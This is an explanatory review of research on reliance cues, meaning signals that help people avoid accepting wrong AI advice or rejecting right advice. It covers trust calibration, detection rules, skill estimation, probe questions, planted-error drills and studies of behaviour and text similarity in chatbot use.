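# Real-time cues that tell people they are relying on an AI too much or too little

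## What is a reliance cue, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A reliance cue is anything a system shows or does during a task to make a person reconsider how much to rely on an AI. It may be a warning sign beside a button, a falling tone, a sentence that argues against the AI's own recommendation, or a delay of a few seconds before the person can accept an answer. Many cars give such a cue when a driver using lane-keeping takes both hands off the wheel. Researchers have tried others on people flying simulated drones, doctors reading an AI's diagnosis, and volunteers answering science questions with an AI's help.

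Reliance cues are meant to help people avoid accepting AI output that is wrong or rejecting output that is right. If an AI were flawless, people could simply accept everything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that the best policy is just as simple when an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. The person should then always rely on the AI if it does better on average, and never if it does worse. Cues are for the remaining cases, where the AI makes errors that the person has some chance of noticing.

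### Misuse and disuse

The idea grew out of research on automation that predates today's AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Muir's 1987 model of how people calibrate their trust in decision aids. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary by distinguishing the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, then treated misuse and disuse as two forms of inappropriate reliance. They used misuse for failures in which people rely on automation while unknowingly violating its critical assumptions, and disuse for failures in which people reject what the automation can do.

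The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard case of misuse. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Mehrotra and colleagues also mention a case of disuse, in which operators' distrust of their control systems contributed to a train accident at Baltimore.

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, call Lee and See's 2004 review the most cited work on its subject. Lee and See argue that trust guides how people rely on complicated automation because people cannot fully understand it or foresee every situation that will arise. That seems at least as true of a large language model, since even its developers cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer.

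Much of the work that followed tried to keep trust accurate by continuously showing people more information about the system. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) proposed monitoring the user's behaviour and giving a cue only when it looks wrong.

### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will do the task well, which a researcher has to ask about or infer. Reliance is acting on the AI's output or handing it a task, which anyone can observe. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, or using the AI where the person would do better alone. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, or working alone where the AI would do better. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the AI's reliability.

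Trust and reliance tend to move together. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each case. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Each condition had only 20 doctors, but the differences are in the expected direction.

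Still, trust and reliance are only loosely linked. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but judges the adviser's advice to be the best option. A client may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Earlier studies cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people took advice from systems they had reservations about.

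A reliance cue should be judged by what people do after seeing it, because it could correct their beliefs about an AI without changing their decisions. In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, an early kind of decision aid. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, the information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Trust ratings also don't show whether reliance was appropriate, according to Raees and Papangelis (2026) in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. People can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

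### Four outcomes and two error rates

Experimenters usually measure over-reliance and under-reliance by having a person answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. When the person's first answer differs from the AI's in a task with two options, there are four possible outcomes, because the person can switch to the AI's answer or keep their own, and the AI can be right or wrong.

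| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI | Over-reliance |
| Person keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The under-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a right AI in which the person keeps their own answer. Srinivasan and Thomason use these two rates, while Schemmer and colleagues report the matching success rates. When there are more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason count a switch from one wrong answer to the other as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out.

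Either rate can mislead when read alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice. Participants who saw the advice without explanations kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants switched to the AI's answer only 30% of the time when it was right, barely more than the 28% when it was wrong. People who rarely change their answers and can't tell good advice from bad would do roughly the same. Participants who also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict switched 31% of the time when it was wrong and 39% when it was right, a modest gap.

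Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. In those cases, the final answer would look the same whether the person weighed the advice, skimmed it or never read it. For this reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, do not count these cases as reliance, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a separate accuracy score for initial disagreements. However, Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used an older scoring method that includes agreements. Under that method, someone who starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps that answer counts as over-reliant, even though the AI may not have influenced them.

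Agreeing with an AI also carries risk. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so shared mistakes may be especially hard to catch. Schoeffer and colleagues also observe that in many real decisions, people don't form their own answer before the AI's advice arrives. Without that answer, there is no initial disagreement to score.

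### A hundred disagreements

In a hypothetical task with two options, a person's first answer differs from the AI's in 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 of them and the person in the other 40. Without a cue, the person switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. The person therefore ends up with 65 correct answers, 45 from switching and 20 from keeping their first answer. The table compares this result with those for a well-aimed cue and for a cue that makes the person distrust the AI whether or not it is right.

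| | Switches when AI is right (of 60) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 40) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 45 | 20 | 25% | 50% | 65 |
| Good cue | 40 | 8 | 33% | 20% | 72 |
| Blanket distrust | 20 | 4 | 67% | 10% | 56 |

Reducing over-reliance does not by itself improve performance. The good cue prevents 12 bad switches but also 5 good ones, for a net gain of 7 correct answers. Blanket distrust prevents 16 bad switches but also 25 good ones. It has the lowest over-reliance in the table but the worst result, below even the 60 correct answers the person would get by accepting everything.

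This count weights all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, even blanket distrust would be better than having no cue. It would still be worse than the good cue until that ratio passed 5.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a more general result for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of all cases, and the person follows a share *a* of its advice without regard to whether it is right. In a two-option task the expected accuracy is

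*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

If a person choosing between two options can't tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice, following more of it raises their expected score whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following 70% of its advice gives 58% correct on average, and following all of it gives 70%. A cue that only makes such a person more sceptical will lower their expected score.

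A person who follows 70% of the recommendations from a 70% accurate AI can still make poor decisions, even though the matching percentages might make them look perfectly calibrated. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with an example of ten decisions. If the AI is right in seven and the person follows seven of its recommendations, the person can get 4, 6, 8 or 10 decisions right, depending on which seven they follow. A reliance cue has to help people choose better which recommendations to follow.

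*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar trade-off among human raters who checked facts with an AI assistant on items about which the model was unsure. The versions of the assistant that helped raters most when its judgement was correct also hurt them most when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence and search results worked better. When the model was right, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference too small to count as an effect.

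### Why bad calibration lasts

Experience often does not correct people who rely on an AI too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada explain that people recalibrate only in response to new evidence, which they don't get until they change what they are doing. For example, someone who caught an AI in an error early on and has worked alone ever since will never find out whether it has improved. Similarly, people who accept every answer unchecked may never notice the AI's mistakes.

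People's starting assumptions make it easy to rely on an AI too much or too little. Lucas and colleagues describe a common belief that machines are perfect. People hold this belief until they see a machine make a mistake, and then their trust drops quickly. Better performance can restore that trust, but only if the person is still using or watching the machine.

The trap is weaker when people get results quickly. Srinivasan and Thomason told their participants the right answer after every problem, so even those who had ignored the AI got new evidence each round. Many jobs don't provide this feedback. Okamura and Yamada withheld the right answers in their drone experiment because a real system inspecting roads from the air would not have them either. In such settings, a cue gives people a reason to reconsider their reliance on the AI that their normal routine would not.

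### Adaptive cues, always-on displays and timers

An adaptive cue appears only when the system detects or predicts misplaced reliance. An always-on display, such as a confidence percentage beside each answer or a reliability gauge in the corner of a screen, stays visible whatever the user does. A timed reminder appears after a set number of minutes, whether or not there is a problem.

Displays and timers are easier to build because they require no judgement about the user. But a display requires an estimate of the AI's reliability, and the user has to notice the display and act on it. The evidence on displays is mixed. Okamura and Yamada cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved both calibration and team performance. In Okamura and Yamada's own drone experiment, however, people without cues kept relying on a failing system while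 a gauge showed its decline. A timer interrupts careful users as often as careless ones, and needless interruptions can cause alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts.

An adaptive cue can appear only when a decision is doubtful. But the system has to judge whether the user is relying on the AI appropriately, and it can be wrong. It may raise a false alarm, giving a cue when reliance was appropriate, or give no cue when the person is making a mistake. In the hundred disagreements, an answer key showed which decisions were mistakes. A live system has no such key, and if it could tell that the AI's answer was wrong, it could simply correct the answer. Instead, it has to judge reliance from what the person does and from an estimate of whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right under the current conditions.

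## How can a system tell that someone is relying on it wrongly when the task is a series of choices?

In some tasks, people work through a series of similar cases and decide whether to handle each one themselves or give it to the AI. Inspecting road images for potholes works this way, and screening airport baggage can too. Misplaced reliance is easiest to detect in these tasks because every case leaves a record of what the person chose.

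### Okamura and Yamada's rule

Okamura and Yamada's rule for their simulated drone uses the AI's chance of success on the current task (*A*), the person's chance of success working alone (*H*), and the person's choice. Under this rule, a person over-relies on the AI if they choose it when *H* is greater than *A*, and under-relies on it if they work alone when *H* is less than *A*.

Two beliefs lie behind the choice. *Â* is the person's estimate of the AI's chance of success, which is their trust in it. *Ĥ* is their estimate of their own chance, or self-confidence. The full conditions are:

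Over-reliance: *Â* > *Ĥ* and *H* > *A*

Under-reliance: *Â* < *Ĥ* and *H* < *A*

A system can't observe either belief, so Okamura and Yamada infer which is greater from the person's choice. They assume that people who hand over a task think the AI is more likely to succeed than they are, and that people who keep it think the opposite. The system then only has to work out whether *H* or *A* is greater.

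The rule therefore misses some cases that a test of calibration would detect. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time, and a person would succeed 75% of the time alone but believes the AI succeeds 99% of the time. That person trusts the AI too much but gets no cue, because handing over the task is still the better choice.

The rule also classifies a choice by the odds, regardless of the result. In the experiment's simulated storm, the drone's automatic inspection was right only half the time, so about half of the choices that the rule marked as over-reliance would have led to a correct answer anyway. A user who later learned the answers might mistake a justified cue for a false alarm.

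The algorithm marks each choice that meets the condition for over-reliance and shows a cue only if the current choice and at least one of the previous two are marked. For example, during a storm, someone who chooses the AI, then works alone, then chooses the AI again gets a cue on the third task, but someone who works alone twice in between does not get one. This three-task window filters out one-off choices, but it also delays the cue.

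Okamura and Yamada's 2020 experiment tested only the over-reliance half of the rule. Okamura's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), added the under-reliance half, using the same window. It also applied the method to steering a drone, where the user can switch between autopilot and manual control at any moment.

People sometimes hand a task to the AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time. To allow for this, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *H* by a coefficient, γ, that falls below 1 when the person would rather not do the task by hand. If *H* is 80% and *A* is 70%, choosing the AI counts as over-reliance. With a γ of 0.8, the adjusted *H* is 64%, so the same choice no longer counts as over-reliance. The designer would have to find a suitable γ by experiment.

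To apply the rule, a system must work out for itself who should do each task. Okamura argues that it still shouldn't assign the work, because the human user is responsible for the outcome and so should make the final decision.

### How good is this person at this case?

Designers can often estimate *A* from the AI's sensors, its algorithms and the current conditions. In the drone experiment, Okamura and Yamada set *A* themselves, at 90% in good weather and 50% in the storm. *H* is harder to estimate because it depends on the person as well as the case.

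Okamura and Yamada did not measure *H* for each participant. They designed the images so that people would succeed more than 75% of the time on average, and assumed that bad weather would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. They based this assumption on research in which people recognised blurred and noisy images better than the best neural networks of the time. The rule therefore treated the AI as better than every participant in good weather and worse in bad weather. This was correct on average. Manual inspections were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in bad.

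Averages can still be wrong for individuals. Before the second experiment, Okamura had 32 other people inspect the images without the AI. They were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad weather, while the AI's rates were 88% and 50%. People led by 29 points in bad weather, so they should almost certainly do the work themselves. In good weather the AI led by only 5 points, and people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. Some of that spread was chance, but some people probably did better than the AI. A detector that used the average would wrongly mark such people as under-reliant when they chose to inspect the images themselves.

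Okamura and Yamada suggest using practice trials to estimate a person's success rate, since people often practise on a new system anyway. However, a short practice session gives only a rough estimate. If a person's true success rate is 80%, the standard error after 20 trials is about 9 percentage points, so they could easily score below an AI that is right 70% of the time. After 100 trials the standard error is still 4 points. Practice also measures average skill, and someone who is good on average may be poor at the kind of case at hand.

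A system can also use evidence from a control group, people who do the same cases without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used such groups to infer reliance in studies that had not recorded people's first answers. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI on a case and only 10% of the advised group did, the advice reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. This method could show which cases tend to mislead people, but not whether a particular user is being misled now.

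### Estimating skill from similar cases

In a small study, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023, *Who Should I Trust*) tried the simplest approach, asking people how sure they were, and found no statistical relationship between confidence and accuracy. They then developed a way to estimate a person's chance of being right on each case from that person's own decisions.

Their task was to predict from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

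1. The person judges 20 cases without the AI.
2. The system fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules that approximate how the person decides.
3. The person corrects any rules that don't match their thinking.
4. For a new case, the system finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers, applies the person's rules to them and counts how often the rules get them right.

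The last step gives closer matches more weight. A past case at distance *d* from the new one has the weight *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*). It scores *w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5 if the person's rules get it right, and (1 − *w*) × 0.5 if they get it wrong. The estimate is the average score of the ten cases.

Suppose the person's rules get eight of the ten past cases right. If all ten are identical to the new case, the estimate is 80%. If all ten are at a distance of 2, each right one contributes 0.75 and each wrong one 0.25, so the estimate falls to 65%. The less the past cases resemble the new one, the closer the estimate moves to 50%. If the AI is 70% confident, the person would count as the better judge at 80% but not at 65%.

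Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 people. The corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their answers to 20 further cases. People's estimated accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at *r* = 0.48, so the estimates accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in actual accuracy. In cases that only the person or only the AI got right, comparing the two estimates identified the correct answer 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the usual method of favouring the AI whenever its confidence exceeds 70%.

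That is a real improvement, but the method still favoured the wrong one in almost a quarter of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Ma and colleagues left out cases where both were right or both were wrong, since favouring either would make little difference to the result. Those cases matter for a reliance cue, because a needless cue still interrupts the user.

The main experiment drew 293 complete responses, of which 289 passed the attention checks. One group worked alone and another saw the AI's advice with its confidence. Three more groups used the estimates in different ways:

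| Condition | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | No AI | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | Advice with both estimates side by side | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | Advice only after a first answer, if the person was probably better | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation but no advice, if the person was probably better | 75.4% |

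The AI alone was right 70% of the time. All three groups that used the estimates did better than both the AI alone and people alone, but only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. The groups improved mainly by rejecting wrong advice. Direct display and the adaptive workflow helped particularly when the AI was confident but wrong, because its confidence score is misleading then.

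Not everyone accepted being assessed. Of the 59 people who saw the estimates, 14 doubted them and 15 ignored them. One objected that "the AI did not actually know about me". Withholding advice also had a drawback. When the AI was right but unsure, people in the adaptive recommendation group did worse than those in the AI confidence group, perhaps because they had got used to working without the AI.

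Ma and colleagues' method could supply both *H* and *A* for Okamura and Yamada's rule, case by case. But each user must complete 20 cases unaided and edit some rules, and the method doesn't update as the user learns. It was tested on cases made up of five facts about a person, which fit into if-then rules much more easily than an X-ray or a legal contract does. The participants were not experts, and Ma and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would model experts well.

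Some later systems learn what kind of help suits each person without estimating their skill on every case. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tries different forms of support and gradually favours those that work for the user. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach depends on people responding consistently to a given form of support, when their experience with it may change how much they trust it. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes 2026 work by Buçinca and Gajos that used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to choose the type of assistance. In many cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone.

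### Inferring trust from past results

A system could instead detect when a user's trust is unusually high or low. Srinivasan and Thomason's cues worked this way, but users had to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem. Few people would accept that in everyday work, so the researchers tested whether a system could infer the ratings from the history of the interaction.

They compared five estimators, using 45 user sessions to fit them and another 30 sessions, with 900 interactions, to test them. One estimator was the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. Another was the gap between the AI's accuracy and that of the user's first answers. A third kept a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong:

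new score = *r* × (+1 or −1) + (1 − *r*) × old score

Here *r* sets how quickly old results lose influence. If *r* is 0.3 and the old score is 0.5, a correct answer raises the score to 0.65 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05. The fourth estimator also weighted each result by the AI's stated confidence, so a mistake lowered the score more when the AI was more confident. The fifth was a linear regression that predicted how much trust would change after each problem.

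| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's last five results | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score with confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Linear regression | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches half the cases and is right in half its alarms scores 0.5. None of the five scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. The regression tracked trust best overall but was poor at spotting high trust, which is when over-reliance is most likely.

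At least four of these estimators also use the accuracy or correctness of the AI's earlier answers, which the system knew because the experiment had an answer key. Many real systems don't have one. Even a perfect measure of trust would not identify over-reliance. In the same research, doctors rejected most of the AI's wrong diagnoses even when their trust was high. High trust is a sign that a mistake is more likely, but it is weak evidence that the person is making one.

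### Gaze and physiological signals

Asking people about trust interrupts their work, and questionnaires may miss rapid changes in trust during a task, as *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore looked for signals they can record continuously, such as eye movements, sweating, heart rate and brain activity.

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that higher trust in automation goes with lower skin conductance, which falls when people sweat less. The suggested reason is that people who trust a system are under less mental strain. But people may also be calm because the case is easy, or tense because they are short of time. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes skin conductance and heart-rate measures as exploratory and unlikely ever to correlate more than moderately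 with trust.

Brain activity might track trust more closely, but it is harder to record. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded 62 channels of EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured by sensors on the scalp. Participants reported their trust whenever they wished during a team task, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person because the relevant signals differ between people. A drone operator or a doctor would therefore need the equipment and a personal calibration session.

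Eye tracking is less of a burden. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024) looked for eye movements that distinguish over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust in people supervising automated systems. Gaze could also show whether someone read the AI's evidence before accepting its answer. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI assistant that follows the user's gaze and adjusts its help to what the user seems to need. The assistant improved recall and targeted help more precisely, but it did not adapt to whether users were relying on it too much. The paper also warns that the risks of such assistants call for explicit governance and user controls.

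These signals may add little when the task is made up of clear choices, because under Okamura and Yamada's rule the choice already shows whether the person trusts the AI more than themselves. A sensor would estimate the same thing less directly, and would not show who is more likely to be right. Physiological signals would be more useful for predicting a poor choice before the person makes it, or for work that has no separate choices to record. For conversations with a chatbot, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of overreliance in the record of users' actions.

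### Planted errors and probe questions

A system can deliberately give someone a wrong answer to test whether they accept it. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) call these tests probe questions. Their participants played doctors treating as many alien patients as possible in a 20-minute shift, and a timer added pressure. Each patient was a logic puzzle. Some puzzles came with an AI recommendation, which was always wrong on probe questions.

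After only two probes, the researchers could predict with more than 90% accuracy who would over-rely on the AI in later puzzles. This is far more accurate than any of the trust estimators, although the task was easier. The researchers had divided participants into a more and a less over-reliant half, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. "Over-reliant" therefore means more over-reliant than the typical participant, and in a careful group such a person might over-rely only a little.

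Probes need to be easy enough for the person to solve. Swaroop and colleagues expected easy questions to work best because almost anyone might follow the AI on a hard one. Someone who misses a planted error on a hard case may not know the answer and might have done no better alone.

Two probes identify a person who tends to over-rely, but not the moments when they do so. Swaroop and colleagues also suspect that the tendency depends on the task and perhaps on how people feel that day, so a system would have to repeat the test. Wrong advice can't reveal under-reliance, but a system could test for it without deception by giving correct advice on cases whose answers it already knows and measuring how often the person rejects it.

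*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in real workplaces, much as companies test staff with fake scam emails. An investigator first chooses the kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. After the drill, the investigator repairs any harm, explains the exercise to the staff and helps those who missed the error, starting with a simple warning.

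Planting an error can take little more than an extra instruction to the AI. In one demonstration, Hunter and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model, which heart disorder is associated with a particular heart sound. The model usually gave the correct answer, atrial septal defect (a hole between the heart's upper chambers). When told to mislead the user convincingly, it chose aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) and gave a short explanation.

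Hunter and colleagues have not tested the drills in an experiment, and they describe several ways drills could do harm. Someone might act on the false advice before anyone corrects it. Staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. For hospitals, they suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies or that some doctors have the power to suspend them.

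### When half the cues are false

Even a detector that seems fairly good can produce many false alarms, because appropriate reliance is usually more common than over-reliance. If people over-rely on the AI in 20 of 100 interactions, and the detector catches 12 of those but wrongly flags 12 of the other 80, half of its flags are false alarms.

| | Over-reliant (20) | Appropriate (80) |
|---|---|---|
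| Cue | 12 | 12 |
| No cue | 8 | 68 |

The detector catches 60% of the over-reliance and wrongly flags only 15% of the appropriate interactions, yet half of its 24 cues are false. It classifies 80 of the 100 interactions correctly, the same number as a detector that never gave a cue. Its F1 is 0.55, slightly higher than any of Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators achieved for high or low trust.

The share of false cues grows as over-reliance becomes rarer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI models answering questions. The AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and people missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help. If the same detector monitored 1,000 cases with 17 instances of over-reliance, it would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 147, so roughly 94% of its cues would be false. In the study, over-reliance rose above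 10% when the AI models agreed on a wrong answer, but even at 10%, more than two-thirds of the cues would be false.

A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more over-reliance. Okamura and Yamada's three-task window may balance these errors better. Suppose people rely on the AI well or badly for several tasks in a row, and the detector's mistakes are independent from one task to the next. If the system gives a cue only when the detector flags the current task and at least one of the previous two, the detector in the first example would catch about 10 of the 20 over-reliant interactions and wrongly flag about 3 of the other 80. About three-quarters of the cues would then be right, up from half.

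That improvement depends on the mistakes being independent, and the most likely mistakes are not. If a system underestimates how good someone is, it will do so on every similar case. A skilled inspector whom the system rates as average would repeatedly get cues for under-reliance, and waiting for a second flag would not prevent them.

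## Can misplaced reliance be detected in open-ended work with a chatbot?

Misplaced reliance can so far be detected only roughly in open-ended work with a chatbot. Researchers have found habits that tend to go with over-reliance, such as pasting in whole paragraphs unedited. But the habits differ from task to task, and the researchers did not have enough data to build a detector from them.

Okamura and Yamada's rule for drones needs a recorded choice between the person and the AI, and chat rarely provides one. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) contrasts chat with the usual reliance experiment, in which a person accepts or overrides a single recommendation. Chatbot users rephrase their questions, ask for changes and combine parts of several answers. They may also read an answer, close the window and act on it the next day, which leaves the same log as ignoring it.

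Many chat tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ in almost every sentence, and a mistake in the final text may be hard to trace to a particular exchange. A system could use a language model to judge the result, but that model may also make mistakes.

The log also has no record of what the person would have done alone, because few people draft an essay before asking a chatbot to write it.

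Asking users how much they trust the chatbot may not fill these gaps. Pyae surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users, and found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (*r* = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The interval rules out a strong link, but each rating came from a single question, and people may also overstate how often they check.

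### Planted errors and five habits

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, researchers looked for over-reliance in how people type, scroll and paste. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a GPT-4 chatbot with instructions to make specific, plausible mistakes and defend them if challenged. Each participant did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

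- **Quiz:** rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. Participants did one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it.
- **Summary:** summarise a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 planted errors, such as "cells" where the article had "particulates".
- **Trip:** collect information for a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave 20 false details, including wrong admission prices, which participants could check online.

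For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. Someone who kept 5 of the 20 false travel details scored 0.25. This score is easy to calculate, but a very short summary would get a low score because it has room for few errors.

The quiz score compared the ranking each participant made with the chatbot to one they made alone. The researchers measured how far each ranking was from an expert's, subtracted the unaided error from the error with the chatbot, and rescaled the differences to run from 0 to 1 across participants. Suppose someone misplaces items by an average of 2 places alone and 4 places with the chatbot, a difference of 2. If the differences across the group run from −1 to 4, that person scores (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The score measures how much someone was misled relative to the rest of the group,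 so 0.6 has no fixed meaning outside it.

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. Five patterns emerged:

| Behaviour | Task | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
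| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolling through the task page at the start, with pauses |
| Going back to the AI's answer | Quiz | A glance at the answer before each ranking | One look at the answer, then a run of rankings |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at precise points |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and deleting on the chatbot's page | Pattern absent |

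Most of these patterns fit the common picture of careless and careful users, but the last does not. The people who paused and then questioned the chatbot had high over-reliance scores, even though they seemed to suspect that something was wrong. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed with it, and reported that "it convinced me". Only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot was instructed not to back down. Still, a detector that treated every follow-up question as a sign of care would have misjudged them.

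### How well did behaviour separate the two groups?

To find the patterns, the researchers cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network compressed each window into a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. The researchers kept the 54 clusters whose over-reliance scores were similar in the data used to form the clusters and in data held back for testing.

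Of those 54 stable clusters, 18 had significantly higher or lower over-reliance than the rest of the data. The other two-thirds did not help distinguish levels of over-reliance. Four of the five patterns in the table appeared in only one task, so a detector tuned to copying and pasting in trip planning might be of little use in a quiz.

The scores also don't show when during a task someone relied too much or too little, because each window had the person's score for the whole task. If someone caught an error in one minute and pasted in three others in the next, both minutes had the same label. Like probe questions, the patterns might identify a person who tends to over-rely, but the study could not test whether they identify the right moment for a cue.

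The researchers note that these patterns may have innocent explanations, since the 15-minute limit may have made people rush and poorly motivated participants may paste quickly whatever they think of the AI. They suggest treating the patterns as soft triggers for mild help. For example, after repeated pasting, a system could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text for the user to check. They had between 60 and 70 usable logs for each task, which they considered too few for a predictive model, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate of such a system are unknown.

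### Does the text look like the AI's?

Another approach is to compare what a person writes with what the AI suggested. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a finished paragraph for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task.

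They used four measures of similarity, covering words, structure, meaning and sentiment. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If two texts each contain 100 distinct words and share 20 of them, the score is 20 / 180, or about 0.11.

People writing about the same story will share many words and ideas anyway. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had never seen it:

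| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The baseline matters most for the measure of meaning. People who saw the suggestion scored 0.676 and people who had not seen it scored 0.642, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without that baseline, 0.676 might look like heavy borrowing. The differences on the other three measures were small, though they reached or bordered on significance.

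The effect was clearer when people saw a finished paragraph. Word similarity rose from 0.104 to 0.128, which is about four more shared words between two texts with 100 distinct words each. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would still put about a third of people in the wrong group. The cut-off would also only identify who saw a suggestion, which a chatbot's log already records.

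Similarity measures can also miss borrowed ideas, because a story can draw on an outline without repeating many of its words. Of the 37 people who reported using the suggestion, 22 were doing the creative task, where similarity in words, structure and meaning barely changed.

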